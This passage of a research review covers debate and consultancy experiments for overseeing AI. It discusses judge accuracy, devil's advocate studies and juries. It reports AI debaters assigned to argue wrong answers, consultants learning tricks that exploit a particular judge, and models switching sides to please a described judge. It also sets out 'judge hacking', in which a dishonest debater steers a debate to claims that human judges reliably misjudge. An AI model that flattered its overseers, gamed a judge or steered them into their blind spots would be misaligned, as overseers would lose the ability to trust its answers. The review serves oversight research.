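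There is little evidence of a trend with human judges. The team ran one extra experiment with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. People judged these debates less accurately than those between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the trend. But they did about equally well with the two weaker models, even though AI judges had rated them 139 Elo points apart. Ratings based on AI judges may not predict well what persuades people.

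### How much came from the quotes

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of the quotes by running debate and consultancy with only arguments, only quotes, or both. In both formats, the AI judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotes alone. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered its accuracy because they gave the wrong side more ways to be persuasive. The team still kept the arguments because people find transcripts that include them more natural to read.

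This counts somewhat against the idea that debate works because arguing exposes lies. In this task, the verified quotes seem to have helped the judge more than the arguing did. The human judges would probably agree, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotes. Better debaters also used more verified quotes, which could explain part of the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

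The team accepts that its results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge could not tell. Even a verified quote proves only that the words are in the story, not that they support the answer. In a debate that Arnesen and colleagues print, one debater argues that a family is travelling to make money. As evidence, it quotes the grandfather's complaint that some '23 models "never were any good", and says the family is disappointed with its investment in a vehicle.

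A small experiment posted online in 2026 shows that this sort of checking can help the wrong side win. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented countries three times. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of the countries, but in some versions it could ask another model whether a description supported a claim. When the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, the wrong side won 1.9% of debates with no checks, about 9% with one or two checks, and 5.3% with five. With a smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, the wrong side won 18.6% with no checks and 26.1% with two.

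The experimenter read the debates in which checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. With the larger judge, about 60% of these errors came from the checker wrongly rejecting a true claim from the honest debater. The smaller judge usually checked a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater, then concluded that the whole case was sound. So a few checks can be worse than none if the judge picks the wrong claims or the checker makes mistakes. Khan and colleagues' program checked every tagged quote and didn't have to interpret anything, which avoids the checker's mistakes but still leaves the judge to decide what is relevant.

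The same experiment makes the worry about invented stories look less serious, because the larger judge was almost always right even without checks. But nobody had selected those debaters' speeches for persuasiveness, and a better liar might have fooled the judge more often.

### How much came from hiding the text

Before they settled on hiding the story from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters could. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions. On all but one, a set about common misconceptions, it did worse than when it answered the questions directly. Claude 2 didn't benefit from reading GPT-4's debates either. A judge with the same information as the debaters can rely on its own knowledge and ignore them, as the mixed results of Kenton and colleagues also suggest.

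Hiding the text therefore leaves room for a large improvement, because an unaided AI judge could only guess at these questions and almost any honest quotation would help it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* repeats a similar objection, that verified quotes and privileged access to the text limit how well QuALITY debates can test the advantages that theory predicts.

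### How much came from the opponent

An opponent can supply the evidence that a dishonest adviser leaves out. Khan and colleagues read all 161 sessions in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, and noted every cause they could find. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from the dishonest consultant. In the failed debates, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotes (67%). In 26%, the honest debater didn't respond properly to its opponent.

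These counts can't separate the value of hearing a second case from the value of rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues designed two further versions of consultancy to separate them. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the two verdicts. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's speech.

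| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Giving the judge both cases to compare accounts for seven of the nine points of accuracy between ordinary consultancy and debate, so the debaters' replies to each other account for at most two. Debates with one round, in which nobody can reply, were also as accurate as debates with two. Similarly, in earlier work by Khan and colleagues, AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate with more.

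More recent work with nothing hidden from the judge supports the same conclusion. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about experiments by Elasky and colleagues on programming and logic puzzles, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the later rebuttals changed little. The two sides may not even need to oppose each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker judges heard pairs of stronger models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy was higher in 10 of 12 conditions when the models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated.

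This is a problem for the original case for debate, which depends on refutation exposing liars. Today's debaters may be bad at refuting, or judges may not use refutations, and Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell which. Hard questions about a story may also be a poor test of refutation, because one good quotation can settle them. Rebuttal would matter more in a debate about a long mathematical proof with a single hidden error.

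### Training debaters against themselves

Choosing the best of 16 drafts doesn't change the model that writes them. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates against copies of itself. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The researchers scored each version using the judge's confidence at the end of these branches, then trained the model to make the higher-scoring version more likely. As with best-of-N selection, nobody told the model which answers were true.

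On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same debaters before this training (p < 10⁻⁶). The gain is small, but it is encouraging that the trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The trained consultant quoted 70% less, though that figure is very noisy. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first.

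The consultants also seem to have learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. When the team replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates stayed in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two judges, but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. This matters for using debate as a training reward, because a model can learn one judge's weaknesses without learning to argue well.

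Having an opponent may therefore improve the judge's accuracy more during training than during the session itself. One-round debate and one-round double consultancy look identical to the judge, who reads one speech for each answer in both. But in the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with speeches from models trained to debate than from models trained as consultants. The difference was statistically significant except in the comparison with the final consultant.

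### What still depends on 2023 models

Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, and every model they used is now obsolete. Researchers have since used newer models to compare debate with consultancy, but nobody appears to have repeated the persuasion tournament, the quoting test or the large human trial with current ones.

The AI judge's 54% in consultancy is probably the figure least likely to hold, because it reflects how readily one model agrees. The human judges' 88% could rise or fall. Most of the failures behind it involved honest debaters who chose poor quotes, and a current model should choose better ones whether it is defending the right answer or the wrong one. Khan and colleagues also warn that their debaters had been trained towards honesty, and that debate may work less well with models inclined to deceive.

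## Assigned dissent compared with sincere dissent

In nearly all of these experiments, the agent defending a wrong answer did so because an experimenter told it to. Outside experiments, a judge may face a model that is sincerely mistaken or one that has learned to mislead, and either might argue better than a model following an instruction. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people, using the role of devil's advocate, which comes from the Catholic Church.

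In 1587 the Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fake. It ended the traditional role in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited a sincere critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. It then decided that his argument was irrelevant. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). She suspects that Hitchens still made the Church look harder at the evidence. Her suspicion is a guess about one case, but she also ran experiments comparing appointed critics with sincere ones.

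### Appointed opposition compared with none

Management researchers started with an easier comparison, between appointed opposition and no opposition. They compared consensus, in which members talk until they agree, with devil's advocacy, in which an appointed critic challenges a proposal, and *dialectical inquiry*, in which the critic also offers a rival proposal.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, report that earlier studies found better strategic decisions with either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than with consensus. In their own study, groups that used either technique made better recommendations than their members did on average as individuals, possibly because the opposition helped them use what each member could contribute. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical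 inquiry effects*, conclude from past research that both techniques work better than relying on experts without any conflict.

So appointed opposition is better than none, at least for business strategy. Whether it is as good as real disagreement is a separate question.

### The same words from a believer and an appointee

Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began testing this in 1998. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges between $1–$75,000 and more than $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier tests that people would favour a low figure, and every participant chose less than $150,000.

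Each participant saw scripted messages attributed to the others. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion, or made exactly the same argument because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the opinion they already held.

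One possible reason is that these participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one privately agreed with the majority and that another believed what she was arguing, but didn't know what the third believed. In every version, an accomplice typed the same comments over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. The participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led them to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate known to believe her own argument had no such effect.

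Nemeth thinks people treat a role-player differently because they can't hope to change the mind of someone playing a part. A role-player also doesn't show the courage of a person who sincerely disagrees with everyone else. Since the script never changed, the difference has to come from what the participants knew about the speaker, not from weaker arguments.

Judges in AI oversight experiments usually know that someone may have assigned the consultant its answer. Nemeth's results suggest that they may therefore take its arguments less seriously than if they thought the consultant believed them. It isn't clear that taking the arguments more seriously would improve their verdicts, because Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, not correct verdicts. She argues that dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, but becoming more open to the other side may make a judge who starts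 out right easier to mislead.

Real disagreement also worked better than assigned dissent when people wrote their own arguments. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, asked 201 employees and managers which option they preferred, then formed groups of three that either all agreed or included a real minority. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and a real minority prevented this better than a devil's advocate did.

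Assigned and sincere dissent can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups persisted less with a losing course of action when they had both a minority who sincerely disagreed and a devil's advocate.

### AI devil's advocates in human groups

A language model can play devil's advocate so that no one in the group has to make themselves unpopular. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a prediction model. The researchers had deliberately trained that model on skewed data so that it did badly on Black defendants with few earlier crimes.

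OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo played the devil's advocate, which appeared in the chat as a red skull. It argued against the prediction model in some groups and against the initial majority in others. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or kept replying as people talked.

Of these four versions, only the one that argued against the prediction model and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because a standard correction for testing four versions would require a p-value of about 0.01. The gain also came mostly from the kinds of defendant that the prediction model had seen in training. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed the model's wrong advice, which was the problem the team most wanted to solve.

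Based on Chiang and colleagues' accuracy figures, the prediction model was right in about 56% of the cases they used, so an advocate who always opposed it argued for the wrong prediction slightly more than half the time.

Arguing against the majority had no clear effect. Chiang and colleagues think GPT-3.5-turbo may have argued the minority view unconvincingly, and they cite Nemeth's finding that appointed advocates do worse than sincere dissenters. But Nemeth gave both the same words, so her result suggests that the advocate's red skull is at least as likely a cause as weak arguments. Some participants stopped listening to the advocate, including one who wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own."

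Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, did almost the reverse of Nemeth's experiment by concealing that dissent came from a person. Each of their 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", with role descriptions that led the junior to prefer a different option. In one version, an AI posted its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In another, the junior could also privately send the AI objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

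The team expected this to protect the juniors, but the juniors felt less safe and more marginalised than they did without any AI. One junior had hoped the AI would win their opinion more recognition, and felt intimidated when it didn't. A senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with the discussion, but the final decisions stayed largely the same. The juniors' opinions came partly from their role descriptions, so this isn't a pure test of sincerity, but it suggests that an objection can become less persuasive when nobody seems to hold it.

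The best result for AI assistance comes from a task with a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three were asked to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and each member's initial information pointed to a different candidate, so they had to pool what they knew to find the right one. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the discussion without knowing the candidates' ratings. It could summarise, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

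The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 33% (15 of 46) without GPT-5 to 57% (26 of 46) with it, both when it wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. We can't tell how much of this gain came from the devil's advocate, because the groups with GPT-5 had access to all three kinds of help. Part of the gain may also reflect more agreement rather than better judgement, since a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. There is some evidence of better judgement, though, because groups that received GPT-5's messages together shared more private facts about the right candidate (2.3 on average, against 1.7 without GPT-5).

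### Models arguing against their own beliefs

Nemeth kept the words the same and told the audience who was sincere. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models write their own arguments and didn't tell the judge what the models believed. They point out that earlier debate experiments treat defending a wrong answer as lying, although a liar must also believe the answer is false. A debater that believes its wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one.

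To separate belief from truth, the team used 300 questions without an agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each question five times to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

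They also measured how consistent the models were by asking each question six times and calculating the *entropy* of the answers,

−Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers of each kind (either of the two positions, or a refusal to choose). Entropy is zero if the model always answers the same way, and about 1.10 if its answers are spread evenly over all three kinds. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most consistent, with an average of 0.011, and o3 the least, with 0.021. One odd answer out of six gives an entropy of 0.45. Claude's average is therefore what we would see if it gave one odd answer on about one question in forty and never varied on the rest. Consistency isn't proof of belief, however, and Carro and colleagues call their own method relatively weak.

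#### Which side the models chose

Before each consultancy, and before debates in which the models took turns, the team asked a model which side it wanted to defend. They also described the judge in a way that deliberately clashed with the model's belief. When a model put duty above retribution, for instance, they described a vindictive judge who leaned towards vigilante justice.

The models often switched to the side the judge would favour when they were given a description of the judge, but they rarely abandoned their beliefs without that description. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

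This looks like sycophancy, but the models were instructed to convince the judge, so switching was also a sensible way to win. Either way, this is a problem for schemes like Roger's open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its own side. An adviser that knows which answer the judge already likes may choose that one, so a freely chosen position may not be sincere.

#### How persuasive they were

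The judge in the actual sessions was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model told to be objective and given no personality. In the main comparison, the debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously, and every pair of models argued both sides of each question. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. They also won more often in consultancy when defending their own beliefs, whether they had chosen the side or been assigned it.

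Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the advantage also appeared in consultancy, where no opponent refutes anything, so refutation can't be the whole explanation.

A more serious problem is that the judge may already have agreed with the debaters' beliefs. In these debates, it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time on average, regardless of who was arguing. Some of the questions have a fairly obvious answer, such as whether to make fun of a stranger's height when they can't reach the top shelf in a shop. If all four models and the judge think this would be wrong, and the judge ignores the debate, every model will win when it argues for its belief and lose when it argues against it, even if it argues equally well both times. A cleaner test would compare a believer and a non-believer defending the same answer to the same question.

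The debaters also wrote for the judge with the clashing personality described in their prompts, but a neutral judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the verdict. An appeal to revenge might have worked on a vindictive judge but put off Claude 3.5 Haiku.

#### Better arguments that lost more often

The team also asked GPT-5-chat to compare arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, without telling it which side the model believed. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments *against* the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments were also slightly more aggressive.

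Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so leads to more elaborate stories, as in people, but they aren't sure this applies to AI. By GPT-5-chat's ratings, the models made better arguments for the side they didn't believe, yet they lost more often on that side. If those ratings are right, the judge must have been responding to something other than the qualities GPT-5-chat rated, and its own opinion is an obvious candidate. The ratings also suggest that a judge can't detect an insincere debater by looking for unclear or poorly supported arguments.

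#### The advantage of speaking second

When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second won significantly more often in five of the six pairings. If the judge ignored the order, we would expect the second speaker to win about 145 of the 290 debates in each pairing, give or take 17. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and always had the last word, so some advantage is unsurprising.

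However, the first speaker had also chosen its side, often giving up its own belief to please the judge in the description. The second speaker had to take the other side. If the real judge shared the models' beliefs, the second speaker often had the easier case, which would make the effect of speaking order look larger than it was.

### What an assigned liar leaves untested

The human experiments are good evidence that people discount dissent when they know someone asked for it. The evidence that models argue less persuasively against their own beliefs is weaker, but if they do, an assigned liar is an easy opponent because it makes a poorer case and the judge is more suspicious of it.

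Suppose, for illustration, that the debater with the right answer has an Elo rating 200 points higher than an opponent assigned the wrong one. Under the Elo formula, the judge will be right 76% of the time. If half of that lead exists only because the opponent doesn't believe its case, a sincere opponent would reduce the judge's accuracy to 64%. A model trained to defend false answers well might remove the rest of the lead, reducing accuracy to 50%. A judge that does well against assigned liars could therefore fail against these other opponents without any change in how it judges.

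Researchers can get sincere opponents by using questions that a model gets wrong on its own, as Kenton and colleagues did in open consultancy, though such questions are probably also harder. Researchers have also rewarded models for misleading a judge, but this tests the judge against practised liars rather than sincere opponents.

Nemeth's method would also be easy to use with AI advisers. Experimenters could show the same consultancy transcripts to two groups of judges, telling one group that the adviser chose its answer and the other that the answer was assigned. If the first group accepts more answers, with the same increase for right and wrong ones, then believing that the adviser is sincere makes judges more deferential but no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the increase is mainly in wrong answers, then experiments in which judges know that the sides are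 assigned overstate how well those judges would do with an adviser they believed to be sincere.

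## Human judges who begin with a mistaken belief

In Carro and colleagues' debates about moral dilemmas, the AI judge usually chose the same side no matter which debater argued for it. Human judges have opinions too, and on questions of fact those opinions can be wrong. The QuALITY experiments avoid this problem because hardly anyone starts with a view on questions like why Pashkov sold guns to some Cubans. In two other studies, experimenters asked people about real science and recorded their answers before and after the arguments, so we can count how many mistakes the judges corrected and how many right answers they gave up.

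### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They judged specific claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued using reference sources, and the judges could question it over three rounds.

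Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Before the debates, the sceptics were right about 62.0% of the claims and the believers about 64.2%, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor guide to how they would judge a particular claim. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate, but in consultancy the believers fell from 63.4% to 55.9% while the sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Rahman and colleagues highlight improvements of 15.2 points for believers and 4.7 for sceptics, but these are differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, and they mostly reflect what happened in consultancy.

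By our calculation from the published breakdown of the consultancies, believers accepted 86% of the advisers who were right and 71% of those who were wrong, while sceptics accepted 82% and 53%. Believers therefore had higher deference (79% against 67%) and lower truth-tracking (15 points against 29). Sceptics of the scientific consensus also doubted the AI adviser more, which helped them in this test.

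The judge's first answer also affected the outcome. Judges who started out wrong kept their answer in 81% of sessions when a wrong adviser defended it, while those who started out right switched to a wrong adviser's answer in 51% of sessions when it argued against them. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but judges switched to the adviser's answer in 60% of the sessions in which it disagreed with them.

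### Supersonic aircraft and other unfamiliar topics

In October 2026, María Victoria Carro and a larger team published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants answered questions on ten topics that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built reliable ones. The team kept roughly equal numbers of participants who held the true belief and participants who held the false one.

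Participants then chose between two specific statements. In the supersonic example, the choices were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, holding back an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated the question, and each had to reason from the general belief that went with its side. One pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judge had no indication of which debater to believe and wasn't allowed to look anything up.

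Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Among the 80 who heard a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than in debate (58% to 68%).

### How much of the gain could be guessing

Judges who forgot the debate and tossed a coin would also improve on 41.3%, because a coin is right half the time. Coin-tossing could therefore account for a little over half of the improvement (8.7 of 16.3 percentage points). The statistical test doesn't rule this out. It checks whether more people switched to the right answer than away from it, and coin-tossing would have that effect in any group that starts out mostly wrong.

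Counting the switches in each direction is a better test. Judges who answered by tossing a coin would correct half of their mistakes, but they would also change half of their right answers to wrong ones. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the two studies.

| Study and format | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
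| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Unfamiliar topics, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Unfamiliar topics, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In the debates on unfamiliar topics, only 4 of the 38 judges who started out right changed their minds, compared with 19 of the 54 who started out wrong. If all four were guessing, then about a fifth of the judges guessed, since half of guesses would match the judge's original answer. The same rate of guessing would have corrected about 6 of the 54 mistakes, for a net gain of 2 right answers. The actual gain was 15, so guessing probably explains about 2 of the 16 percentage points gained rather than 9. If judges who started out wrong had been no more likely to switch than those who started out right, a split as lopsided as 19 to 4 would occur less than 1% of the time.

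The consultancy judges on the same topics scored 41% and 44%, close to what guessing would produce. They may not have been guessing, because judges who simply followed the consultant would show the same pattern.

In both studies, judges corrected about as many of their mistakes with a single adviser as with two debaters. Debate did better because fewer judges gave up correct answers. This fits the earlier finding that an opponent mainly supplies what a dishonest adviser leaves out, since a judge who already has the right answer needs only a reason to keep it.

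The final figure of 57.6% is weak evidence by itself, because 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Another 232 people read a debate and answered again before discussing it in a group. With them included, accuracy among all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Random guessing would on average have raised it only to 50%, which accounts for 1.5 of those 10 points.

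### The people who were actually mistaken

The results differ for the 143 of the 324 people who held the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 44%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. They corrected 34 of their 103 wrong answers (33%) but changed 11 of their 40 right answers to wrong ones (28%). These rates are so close that guessing could explain about three-quarters of the improvement. People with the true general belief corrected 38% of their wrong answers and changed only 12% of their right answers to wrong ones.

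Besides guessing, persuasion is a possible reason. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft don't exist may have picked the true statement about American policy by luck, and a debater who then ties the false statement to that person's general belief gives them a reason to switch. With only 40 such right answers, we can't tell these explanations apart. But the evidence that debate helps judges is much stronger for those who start with roughly correct beliefs than for those who start with mistaken ones.

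The COVID-19 sceptics did better. After debates, they had corrected 46% of their mistakes and abandoned 17% of their right answers. Many of them were right about the specific claims to begin with, so they are a less direct test of a mistaken belief. Judges were also less likely to correct mistakes they were confident about. Those who were wrong but not very sure switched to the right answer in 62% of debates, compared with 33% for those who were wrong with at least 70% confidence. The confident group corrected 42% of their mistakes with a single adviser, although the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

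Carro's team also tested whether a correction extends to other subtopics. After the debate, they asked 89 people about a different subtopic, for instance about an aircraft accident in 2000 after a debate on policy in the 1970s. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The team suggests that the benefit carried over, because these people did about as well as those asked about the debated question. That comparison is uncertain by around 14 points either way, so the benefit may have carried over only in part, or not at all.

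### When the mistaken belief comes from the model

In these studies, people formed their own opinion before any AI argued its case. In practice, an overseer will often see the model's answer first and may adopt it. Psychologists call the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief *confirmation bias*, and the tendency to assume that a machine is right *automation bias*.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions on medicine, two kinds of law and the invented language Lojban, and could question GPT-3.5 as they liked. The model answered three of the four correctly. The average probability people gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer the model gave.

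The judges were partly able to tell when the model was wrong. The odds they gave to its answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and only about 2 when it was wrong. In 72 conversations, judges got the right answer although the model's original answer had been wrong. The team read these conversations and found that in 40 of them, the judge had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. A model that lies consistently would leave fewer such clues.

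The second experiment gave people far more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers got a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

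It is reasonable to have some extra confidence in a source that is right three times out of four. But twenty minutes of research should still have lowered people's confidence in its wrong answers, and it didn't. The experiment can't show whether people searched for confirmation or couldn't find anything that contradicted the model. Experts who reviewed the research questions thought that often fewer than half would help a non-expert discover a mistake.

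### AI judges with and without a mistaken belief

Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge the COVID-19 debates. Judges told to imitate a person with a particular background and views were right 78.5% of the time. AI judges without such a persona were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. Knowledge from training might help an AI judge outperform a person, but it doesn't explain the roughly 9-point gap between the two kinds of AI judge, because a persona adds no knowledge.

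Results on the unfamiliar topics varied by model. The AI judges in the table had no assigned beliefs, and the human figures come from the 92 people who judged alone.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 30% | 6% |
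| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 18% | 10% |
| People | 41% | 58% | 35% | 11% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline just missed significance (p = 0.068). Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48% accuracy, largely because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 68% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27% when it came second. *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly reports that, on programming and logic puzzles, debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability.

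The paper's title contrasts people, who improve, with AI models, which don't. Much of this contrast comes from how accurate each judge was at the start. Claude Sonnet 4 switched from right answers to wrong ones at almost the same rate as people did, but it started with many more right answers. If people had started at 85% accuracy and switched at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81%. People who knew that much might be harder to mislead, but the calculation shows that one judge's accuracy can rise and another's fall even when they judge in fairly similar ways.

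The team created mistaken AI judges by telling models to hold the false general belief. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in this role rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. These numbers are hard to interpret because the prompt asked the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may just have been playing its assigned role.

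### Errors that judges share

A judge whose mistakes are predictable is a bigger problem than one who makes occasional random mistakes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes systematic human error as a weak point of debate. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

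Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop the point in another 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a hard question into smaller ones until they reach a claim that a person can judge. If people reliably get certain claims wrong, a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate to one of them, even without being especially persuasive. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a jury could reduce this risk if its members don't all make the same mistakes.

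Suppose, for example, that a judge always misjudges 1% of claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 claims. The chance that at least one of them falls in the judge's blind spot is 63%. Now suppose three judges vote, and their 1% blind spots are independent. The debater then needs a claim that at least two judges get wrong, and the chance that the 100 include one is only about 3%. If all three judges have the same blind spot, the chance is 63% again, and adding more judges of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

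Carro's team tried pooling several people's judgements, giving confident judges more weight, and letting judges talk first. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda includes the question of whether these methods would improve the signal used to train a model.

### What juries did

For the human votes, the team sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three. Members of each group had read the same debate but voted separately, without knowing each other's votes. By simple majority, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident members' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028). After the debate, weighted voting got only two more of the 72 groups right than simple majority did.

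Tossing a coin would account for about 4 of the 19 points gained with weighted votes. Voting also magnifies any change that crosses 50%. If the accuracy of independent judges rises from 45% to 60%, the accuracy of three-judge majorities rises from 42.5% to 64.8%, because majority voting moves accuracy further from 50% in either direction. The final 65.3% is therefore more useful than the size of the gain, and with 72 groups it could be off by 11 points either way.

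In a separate experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate in an online chat. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

The team made AI juries from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave each copy a true or a false general belief. In half of the panels, judges with the false belief outnumbered the others by one. With three judges and weighted votes, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55.3%, which wasn't significant, and panels of seven didn't do significantly better. After the debate, panels were right 95% of the time when most judges had been given the true belief and 15% of the time when most had been given the false one, so the vote mostly reproduced the majority's initial belief. When the judges had to agree through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

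Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, as AI agents in groups commonly do, even when they were right. In uniform panels of three, outnumbered judges who had been given the true belief abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time, while those given the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the main comparison of three-judge panels, so it is only weak evidence that wrong answers are more persuasive. Models may also hold on to an assigned false belief more firmly than to an assigned true one.

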